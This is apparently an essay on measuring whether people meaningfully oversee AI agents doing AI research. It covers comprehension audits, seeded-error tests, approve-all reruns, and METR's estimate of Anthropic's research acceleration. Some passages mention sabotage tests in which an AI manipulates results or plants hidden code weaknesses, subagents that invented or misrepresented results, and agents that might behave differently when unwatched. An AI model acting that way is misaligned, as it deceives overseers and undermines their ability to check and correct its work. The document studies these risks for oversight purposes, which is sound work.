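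Another objection is that nobody fully understands trained AI models. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audit only requires contributors to explain what people or agents decided and built, not why a trained network behaves as it does. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that even ordinary software has become too large for anyone to understand completely. The realistic question is therefore which parts somebody must understand. The audit's approach is plausible, though it leaves auditors a lot of discretion about what counts as important.

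The hardest objection is that the heads of human research groups also sign work they could not reproduce. Bodkin and colleagues reply that understanding can be collective, so no single person has to answer everything as long as someone among the responsible people can answer for each important aspect. The head of a university laboratory could pass the audit by bringing the student who ran the experiments. The researcher in the example has nobody to bring, because agents did the rest of the work and the audit doesn't let agents answer. This is the best reason for treating the laboratory head differently from the approver who just clicks.

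The audit is meant to find out whether people can check what the agents do. The agents might explain the filter better than any student, but people would have to check that explanation too.

### Understanding without influence

A researcher might pass the audit with a perfect score, having understood the design, the code and the six conclusions before approving anything. But if they simply agreed with the seven decisions the agents made, the project could still have been de facto autonomous, like the month of research in which a conscientious reviewer found nothing to correct.

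A researcher who understands the work is still useful in such a week, because they could have stopped a bad experiment if the agents had proposed one. But the audit shows only that the researcher was able to intervene, and Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring both understanding and control.

Lumbroso proposes a way for auditors to ask whether approvers understood the work and whether they made decisions about it. Every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. If the researcher can name a result that would have led them to reject a conclusion, and can show that they looked for it, they made a decision. Someone who understands the conclusion perfectly but can't name such a result probably only followed the reasoning without deciding anything.

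### Five questions about one conclusion

Suppose that the sixth conclusion of the example project is that the stricter filter lets the small model reach its current test scores with less computing power. An auditor might ask the researcher these questions:

1. **What did the agents keep the same for both filters, and what differed?** A good answer covers the amount of training text, the size of the model and whether the agents counted the computing power that the filter itself uses. A stricter filter also leaves less text, so the researcher should know whether one model saw the same pages more often than the other.
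2. **What does the filter do with a page it cannot read or score? Please show me in the code.** The researcher doesn't need to know this part by heart but should be able to predict roughly what the code will show.
3. **Which runs failed or were left out, and would the conclusion survive if you put them back?** This tests whether the researcher knows of anything that the agents' summary omitted.
4. **How does the improvement compare with the difference between two runs of the same model?** Someone who knows only that the score went up can't say whether chance explains it.
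5. **What result would have made you refuse this conclusion, and where did you look for it before approving?** People can invent a condition afterward, so the auditor should ask for a trace of the search, such as a chart the researcher opened or a question they put to the agents.

The auditor should not ask what happens inside the model that makes it learn better from the filtered text, because perhaps nobody in the field knows.

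If the researcher answered everything except the second question, they would fail under a strict reading of the rubric, because the code's behavior requires deep understanding and no colleague could fill the gap. The researcher faced 30,000 lines in a week, but the code that matters for this conclusion, which filters the text and compares the two models, might come to about 1,000. At 400 lines an hour, they could have read it in two and a half of the three hours they spent on approvals.

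## Measuring what the human changes

A researcher who could answer all five questions about the filter might still have made no difference to it. A person's contribution from approving work is the difference between the actual result and the one the agents would have reached if software had approved every request.

An assessor can't observe how the same work would have gone without the researcher, but can estimate the researcher's effect in two ways. In a seeded-error test, the assessor places known flaws among the items sent for review and measures what share the reviewer catches. In an approve-all comparison, the agents repeat the project while software grants every approval. Both take far more effort than counting refusals in the approval log, but an assessor can learn very little about the reviewer from that count.

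### What two refusals can mean

The researcher refused two of the 120 code changes. If 1.5% of the changes had a serious flaw, a careful reviewer who caught every one would refuse 1.8 changes on average. If 10% of the changes, or 12 of them, were flawed, a reviewer who caught only 15% of the flaws would also refuse 1.8 on average, but would accept about ten flawed changes.

The expected number of refusals is the number of changes, times the share with a flaw, times the share of flaws that the reviewer catches. The log records only the product, so reviewers who catch very different shares of flaws can produce the same log.

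| Changes with a flaw | Flaws the reviewer catches | Expected refusals | Flawed changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 100% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6% | 25% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.8 | 10.2 |

A rising refusal rate would be just as ambiguous. If the researcher refused six changes the following week, the agents might have got worse or the researcher might have started paying attention. The table is also based on the assumption that the reviewer never refuses sound work. If one of the two refusals was about a file name, the log contains even less evidence of useful review.

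### The seeded-error test

A seeded-error test fixes one of the unknown quantities, because the assessor knows how many flaws there are. For the example project it could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the project writes flawed versions of real code changes, experiment requests and conclusions. An expert confirms that each flaw is serious and that a reviewer could find it in the material provided.
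2. Software mixes these items with ordinary requests in the same format. The researcher knows that the company runs such tests, but not when.
3. The researcher reviews everything as usual. If the researcher approves a planted flaw, the software records the approval and discards the item.
4. The assessor counts a catch only if the researcher refused the item because of the planted flaw, and separately counts refusals of sound items.
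5. Afterward, the researcher learns which flaws they missed.

Discarding the planted flaws in step 3 is essential, because one that reached a live system could spoil a training run or open a security hole. Running the whole test on a copy is safer still. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of this kind for scientific code, in which the researchers inserted 65 defects into a copy of their software.

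The reviewers in that test were AI models, so the results don't measure how many flaws people catch. They do show why the assessor should also count refusals of sound work, since a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. The model that caught the most flaws refused 46 of the 47 flawed changes that reached it, but it also refused 40 of 69 sound ones. The reason for a refusal matters too, because two of those 46 refusals were for something other than the planted flaw.

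The catch rate also depends heavily on which flaws the assessor plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which a Claude model reviewing code found all five textbook bugs every time, but its success on bugs that required specialized knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. For the text filter, a test using only simple coding slips would be weak evidence of whether the researcher would notice that the agents had tuned and tested the filter on the same questions. The planted flaws should therefore include errors in research design.

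Preparing such flaws is probably the most time-consuming part. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert checked sound and flawed versions of 12 small programs in about five minutes a pair. A flaw in a week's research would take much longer to write and check. If each took an hour, 20 flaws would take 20 hours, but reviewing them at the usual pace would take the researcher only about 22 extra minutes.

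Suppose the researcher catches three of the 20 flaws. The catch rate is 15%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from an inattentive one. Even someone who normally catches half of all flaws would catch three or fewer out of 20 in only about one of 800 tests. The 15% rate is also close to the result of Anthropic's experiment, a seeded-error test with one planted item per person, in which 13.6% of paid testers stopped the dangerous command.

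The researcher caught 15% of the planted flaws. If real flaws are about as hard to spot, and the researcher refused two, the week's code probably contained about 13, of which the researcher accepted 11. The ends of the confidence interval give totals of roughly 5 and 60, so the test is much better at showing that the researcher misses most flaws than at counting them.

Planting all 20 flaws in one week would also distort the result, because one code change in seven would then have a planted flaw, and people look harder when errors are common. Planting two a week would be more realistic, but the test would take ten weeks. The tests may also make reviewers more attentive, in which case the measured rate holds only as long as the company keeps testing.

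Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. The system works in an isolated copy of the company's working environment, where it might manipulate test results or insert a hidden weakness into the code. They consider this difficult to set up, and warn that the isolation needed for safety makes the test less realistic. The test also doesn't show whether AI systems would attempt sabotage without instructions.

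### The approve-all comparison

A reviewer might catch every planted flaw and still have no effect on a week in which the agents made no mistakes. To find out whether the researcher changed this project, the company would save everything the agents started with, including the opening paragraph, the code, the data, the versions of the AI models and the limits on time and computing power. The agents would start again from Monday, with software that answers "approved" to each request. An assessor who doesn't know which results came from the rerun would compare the two sets of conclusions, using a rule fixed in advance for what counts as a different conclusion.

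The rerun has to be isolated, since nobody is checking the code. The software should also reply in the same form as the researcher did, and after similar delays, because agents that noticed nobody was reading might work differently.

A full rerun takes another week of the agents' work and another 40 experiments. When refusals are rare, it takes less work to restart the agents from a copy saved just before the first refusal, since until then the researcher did exactly what the software would have done. The software either refuses the change, with the researcher's original comment, or approves it, and then approves everything that follows. Doing this for each refusal shows what each one changed, provided that the researcher influenced the agents only by refusing. If the researcher also attached advice to some of the approvals, the restart has to come before the first piece of advice.

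Chan and colleagues suggest a related experiment that uses groups of research tasks to compare AI systems alone, people alone, and people working with AI under rules set in advance. If the people only review the AI system's work and the combined team does better than the AI alone, their review is improving the results. If people and AI mostly work on separate parts, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of review. The main expense is hiring sufficiently skilled people, and the result depends on their skill. An approve-all comparison avoids the hiring because it starts from a real project that a reviewer has already approved.

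The comparison can easily miss a reviewer's contribution if it is rare. Suppose the researcher makes no difference in 49 weeks out of 50, but in the remaining week stops a mistake that would have wasted a month of computing. An assessor who reran one week at random would have a 98% chance of finding no effect. To have a 90% chance of including an important week, the assessor would need to rerun 114 weeks. A seeded-error test suits such a reviewer much better because the assessor doesn't have to wait for a serious mistake to occur naturally.

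### One changed conclusion out of six

Suppose the agents repeat the week with every approval granted, and five of their six conclusions stay the same. In the original week, the sixth conclusion was that the stricter filter saves computing power, but in the rerun the agents find no difference between the filters.

The sixth conclusion, which changed with the researcher's involvement, answers the question in Monday's paragraph, and the company may use it to decide how to train its next small model. Counting the researcher's contribution as one-sixth of the result would therefore be a mistake. If the changed conclusion had instead been about how long the filter takes to run, the company might have made the same decision either way. The assessor also needs to know which answer is right, perhaps from a larger experiment with fresh test questions, because if the filters don't differ, the researcher's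 involvement made the research worse.

Before crediting or blaming the researcher for a changed conclusion, the assessor has to rule out chance. AI agents can make different choices when run twice with the same instructions, and models trained from different random starting points get different scores. Suppose each conclusion has a 10% chance of changing between two runs with identical approvals. If the six conclusions are independent, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so one changed conclusion in one rerun is almost no evidence that the researcher mattered.

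The agents would have to repeat the work several times both with and without a refusal. Suppose they restart five times with one of the researcher's refusals in place and five times without it. If they reach the original sixth conclusion every time with the refusal and never without it, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce such a split less than 1% of the time. If they reach it four times with the refusal and once without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 10% of the time. Testing two refusals this way would take 20 partial reruns, which a company might accept for a small language model but not for its largest training runs.

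Reading the refused changes can save the assessor some of this work. If one of them would have given one model more training text than the other, it is obvious how refusing it could have altered the sixth conclusion. If both were about file names, the assessor should suspect chance first.

### What people still add

No AI company appears to have published an approve-all comparison of its own research, so the available evidence is less direct. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI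 takes this to mean that agents still need significant steering, which fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists researchers at Anthropic.

The figure doesn't show whether the interventions were necessary. Some researchers may have stepped in out of habit, or answered a question that the agent could have settled itself. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Even in sessions without an intervention, people had contributed by choosing and defining the task.

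In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing people altogether. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was whether training could separately adjust the traits that make up a language model's personality. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question.

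The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

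The agents seem to have lacked someone to tell them which criticism mattered most and when to start over. The experiment can't show how much such advice would have helped, because no version included a researcher giving it. The original papers aren't a fair comparison either, since their authors had worked much longer and used far more computing power. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. With only two papers, the results may not apply to other research, particularly where agents can measure their progress with a score. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits that model's abilities in AI research.

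They asked the original authors to do the grading partly because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An assessor who relies on experts to judge whether the approve-all results are worse would face the same problem, and should ask more than one expert.

### Ideas, corrections, access and restarts

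OpenAI doesn't say what people did when they intervened. A person might have suggested a new hypothesis or only typed a password. An assessor should record the type of each intervention and ask whether simple software could have done the same.

| Kind of intervention | Example from the text filter project | Could simple software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying an idea | The researcher suggests that removing duplicate pages might explain the whole gain. | No |
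| Correcting an error | The researcher notices that the agents tuned and tested the filter on the same questions. | Only for errors that automatic tests cover |
| Unblocking access | The researcher gives the agents permission to read a collection of text. | Yes, by granting permission in advance |
| Restarting a run | The researcher relaunches an experiment after a processor fails. | Yes |

The size of an intervention's effect can be misleading. If the agents can't read the text, the project stops, so the person with the password might appear responsible for all six conclusions. An approve-all comparison avoids this mistake, because the software grants the access and the project continues. The person may still be important for security, but has added nothing to the research.

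Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions in their experiment. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave the agents 24 more hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. After the fix, the software automatically restarted the agent whenever the bug occurred, 14 times in one project and five in the other. Nobody supplied a research idea, but a count of the interventions would not show that.

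AI can also make some of the corrections. Five times in these experiments, agents working for the main agent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been told to double-check their work, and it caught the problem each time.

A change in the intervention rate is hard to interpret without a breakdown by kind of intervention. OpenAI reports that its agents have become good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers as attendance declined. If agents solve more infrastructure problems themselves, the intervention rate could fall sharply while people still supply every important idea.

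### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Adding a human reviewer doesn't always help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

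The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

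This is relevant to approval because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among set options, as an approver does. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small average gain, though it could have been due to chance. If the agents judge code better than the researcher does, the researcher's refusals might therefore make the project worse. An approve-all comparison would count that as a human effect, so the assessor has to report whether the effect was good or bad as well as its size.

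However, the experiments are a poor match for AI research. They date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved much simpler tasks than a week of research. They also measured only performance, but a company may want a person to be able to stop a project for safety reasons even if that person slightly lowers the average quality of the work.

People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants found out the right answers. With such feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse. The evidence for a difference was tentative, though stronger where the AI also explained its recommendations.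 None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so something else could explain the pattern. Still, it's a reason to tell reviewers which planted flaws they missed, as they may otherwise never find out how reliable the agents are.

### Whether one decisive choice is enough

A person might add nothing for weeks and then make one choice that determines the outcome. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, a researcher who told the agents on the second day to abandon their approach and start again might have done more for the papers than someone who checked every line of code. A single sentence can be a large contribution to research, even if it took only a minute to write. OpenAI's account suggests that people there still make most of these choices, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

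But because the sentence takes a minute to write, one person could write it for hundreds of projects. Human working hours would then hardly limit the pace of research, and nobody would need to know what the agents did between choices of direction. Choosing a good question also doesn't prevent a false answer. The researcher in the example may have picked the best possible topic on Monday and still accepted about ten flawed code changes by Friday.

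Good judgment is also hard to tell from luck. If ten ideas for saving computing power were equally promising, a random draw would have worked as well as the researcher's choice. Humans may also not be choosing the direction for much longer. According to Fortune (2026), the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions.

One decisive choice should be enough to show that a person contributed to the result, but not that anyone supervised the rest of the work. An assessor can credit the researcher with the question and still report that the code went largely unchecked. But even crediting the question requires a comparison, and the approve-all rerun can't provide it because the agents receive the same opening paragraph both times. The company would have to give the agents only a general instruction to make small models cheaper to train, and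 see what they chose to work on. If they usually chose text filtering anyway, or something that saved as much computing power, Monday's paragraph made little difference either.

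## Comparing the finding with the speed of progress

Rerunning a project or planting errors in it takes a company's cooperation and a lot of work. The speed of progress is easier to measure across a whole company, and managers can't change it by relabeling who did the work. An acceleration multiplier is the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so a company with a multiplier of 2 now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If people have stopped examining what their agents produce, research should go faster, and the multiplier might show this even if every record lists a human approver.

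### Amdahl's law and the approve button

Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect to expect. If human steps took a share *h* of a project's original time, and AI now does everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

However large *s* becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/*h*. If the human steps took 20% of the original time and don't get faster, the project can speed up by at most a factor of 5. If they took 1%, the limit is 100.

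| Human steps, as a share of the original time | Speedup if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI does the rest 100 times as fast | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours, and people spent 200 of them reading code, checking results and deciding what to do next. If agents did everything else instantly, the project would still take 200 hours, so the maximum speedup is fivefold. If the same people start clicking "approve" and spend only ten hours on those steps, the maximum rises to 100-fold, although the agents are no better.

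In the example project, reading the week's code carefully would have taken 75 hours, and the researcher spent three hours in total on the requests. If the agents had waited while the researcher read everything, the project would have taken at least 112 working hours instead of 40. The quick approvals therefore made the project almost three times as fast.

Review slows a company down less than Amdahl's law implies if the agents can work on something else while they wait. Each result still arrives later, but total output falls only when the reviewers have more to read than they can handle. The law therefore fits a single project better than a company running 300 of them.

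### Full automation without a doubling

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a company can start more agents much faster than it can obtain more processors. A simple formula from economics combines the two:

progress ∝ labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters compared with computing power. The two values in this table are illustrative rather than measured, and the calculation holds computing power fixed.

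| Value of *a* | Progress with five times the research labor | Labor needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |

Suppose a company's agents do every stage of the research and supply five times the labor of its former staff, while people approve everything unread. If *a* is 0.4, progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, just short of a threshold set at double that pace, even though the research is de facto autonomous. If *a* is 0.6, the same company is well past the threshold. Its approval records would not help an assessor determine which value is right.

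The multiplier can also overstate AI's contribution. A company that hires twice as many researchers and buys twice as many processors doubles its progress under this formula, whatever the value of *a* and without any help from AI. This is why Anthropic's threshold includes a condition about what caused the faster progress.

AI may also speed up progress long before full automation. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

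### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

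In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

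Readers of the public version see much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely.

METR's central conclusion is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

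The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method. However, almost every version was near 2, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

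The result also depends on which models an analyst can see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

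The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection, which 80,000 Hours calls the strongest it has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. Ord argues that, after allowing for this gain, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. That may well be true, but readers would have to rely on evidence they can't examine. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but says he ended up convinced.

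METR itself got 1.4 using a different method that included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the rise was catching up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The index might also exaggerate improvement in ordinary work, because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But the index can also miss progress. 80,000 Hours notes that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

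### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but it considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Most of its reasoning for the 80% figure is redacted.

According to 80,000 Hours, the speedup seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had helped them greatly. One said the company had found very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." When researchers work this way, people supply the ideas, but the experiments may determine which ones to pursue, with little further human judgment.

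The largest productivity estimates come from informal polls on Slack. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

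Self-reports of speed probably also overstate the value of the work. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) pointed out that people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, including some that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing. If a researcher makes 30 charts in the time that three used to take, they are ten times as fast at making charts, but the research may be hardly better. A measure of speed can also understate the value of the work, by missing valuable work that was impossible without AI.

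The illustrative formula gives another reason to doubt the polls. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. That would take 3.6 times the research labor if *a* is 0.4 and 2.3 times if *a* is 0.6, both far below 12 times.

### How much labor it takes to double progress

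Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much a gain in researchers' output speeds up progress. Anthropic says that doubling productivity isn't enough to double progress, which is true in the formula for any value of *a* below 1. The size of the gain needed to double progress matters a great deal, because several estimates of the gain in output fall in the disputed range. This table applies the formula to four of them, treating each as the gain for all research labor.

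| Estimate of the gain in output | Gain | Progress if *a* = 0.4 | Progress if *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Lower bound inferred from the amount of code at Anthropic | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 (median) | 4 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 (average) | 12 times | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |

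Based on the staff estimate from March, Anthropic is below a doubling at one value of *a* and above it at the other. Two people who accept the same poll but use different values of *a* could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

The lowest estimate is from *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos. The estimate covers only engineering, so the effect on all research would have been smaller than the figure in the table.

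The second comes from METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), who started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. He argues that if each line is as good and concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

His argument is easiest to follow in the extreme case where coding and other work must increase in proportion. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding became instantaneous, moving the freed time to the other work would only double it, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise is more than this case allows, so either people can partly replace thinking and planning with more code, or much of the new code adds little. One commenter on Kwa's post described the second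 possibility from experience, saying their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi, while Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If *a* is 0.4 in the formula, Greenblatt's range corresponds to 1.4 to 1.9 times the research labor, and Anthropic's figure to at least 2.8 times. They could have disagreed about how much AI was helping researchers, how much that help sped up progress, or both.

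According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong, and he called it a big update toward superintelligence within one or two years. His concession is about the size of the speedup and leaves open whether doubling progress takes three times the research labor or nearly six. That question matters more for judging a company where people only approve AI research. If it takes nearly six times the labor, agents could take over much of the research before progress was fast enough to meet a speed threshold.

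### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI-driven acceleration was still below a factor of 2. METR, which also reviewed a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

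METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied a multiplier of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR told readers that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the July models hadn't crossed the threshold. METR's confidence interval for the benchmark index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to show whether they had.

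Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's policy and went further. In a statement quoted by Zvi, she said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If METR's central estimate is right, that is the natural way to read a rule about two years of progress in a single year.

One technical reason to hesitate is that Anthropic's policy also compares the present pace with what the company would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace would be about 1.7 times that. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic had doubled its historical pace but not yet the pace it would have had without AI. Both the 80% and the doubling are too uncertain to rely on heavily, but they may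 help explain why well-informed people disagreed.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

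The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions also hide most of the evidence on how far AI is responsible, which outsiders would need to judge who does the research. A separate arrangement may help. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

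*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale. On November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

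A day before that filing, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

Relying on expectations avoids waiting for benchmark scores, which arrive only after the research that produced a model. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterward. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and the material it redacted from METR's report includes forecasts for future models.

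Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications" of the determination. One measure it planned for this point is to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and troubling behavior by people or AI systems. If it does this, the records would also give assessors a much better way to work out who made each research decision.

### What speed implies about who does the work

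Anthropic reached its threshold on the speed of progress, while saying that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The same threshold would apply at a company where people had stopped contributing, so an assessor needs evidence other than the speed multiplier to tell the two cases apart.

METR's finding that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers rests on what staff told it, along with internal documents. Those staff know the work better than anyone outside does, but a person who has gradually come to approve the AI's work in name only may sincerely describe this as directing an assistant. METR's measure of speed, an index of benchmark scores, can't correct that mistake because it contains no information about who wrote the code or chose the experiments. The models would improve at the same rate whichever description was accurate.

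An assessor can learn more from speed by combining it with the hours people have available. If an engineer at Anthropic used to spend 15% of the working week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would now take 120% of the week. Even if review had taken only 10%, it would now take 80%, leaving little time for anything else. Unless people used to spend very little time on review, they must now be giving each line less attention or leaving much of the reading to software. The available hours limit how closely people can be checking the code, whatever the approval records show, but this doesn't establish that anything went wrong as a result.

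A company could also measure how much of its speed comes from skipping careful review. It could randomly choose half of 40 similar small projects for careful review, with the agents waiting for each decision. If those projects took three times as long, as the example project would have, then much of the company's speed comes from skipping that review. If they took only a little longer, the company could restore careful review with little delay and would have difficulty justifying why it hadn't.

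## Setting criteria for a meaningful human contribution

An assessor may know how long the researcher in the example project spent on each request, how many planted flaws they caught and what changed when the agents ran alone. Someone still has to decide how much involvement counts as a meaningful contribution. Lawyers and journal editors have dealt with similar questions for years, because their rules depend on whether a person really took part in a decision, an invention or a paper. People have also found ways around those rules.

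### Token involvement in European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an automatic refusal of credit. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person has consented. Because of the word "solely", it seems that companies could easily avoid the rule by paying someone to click through every refusal.

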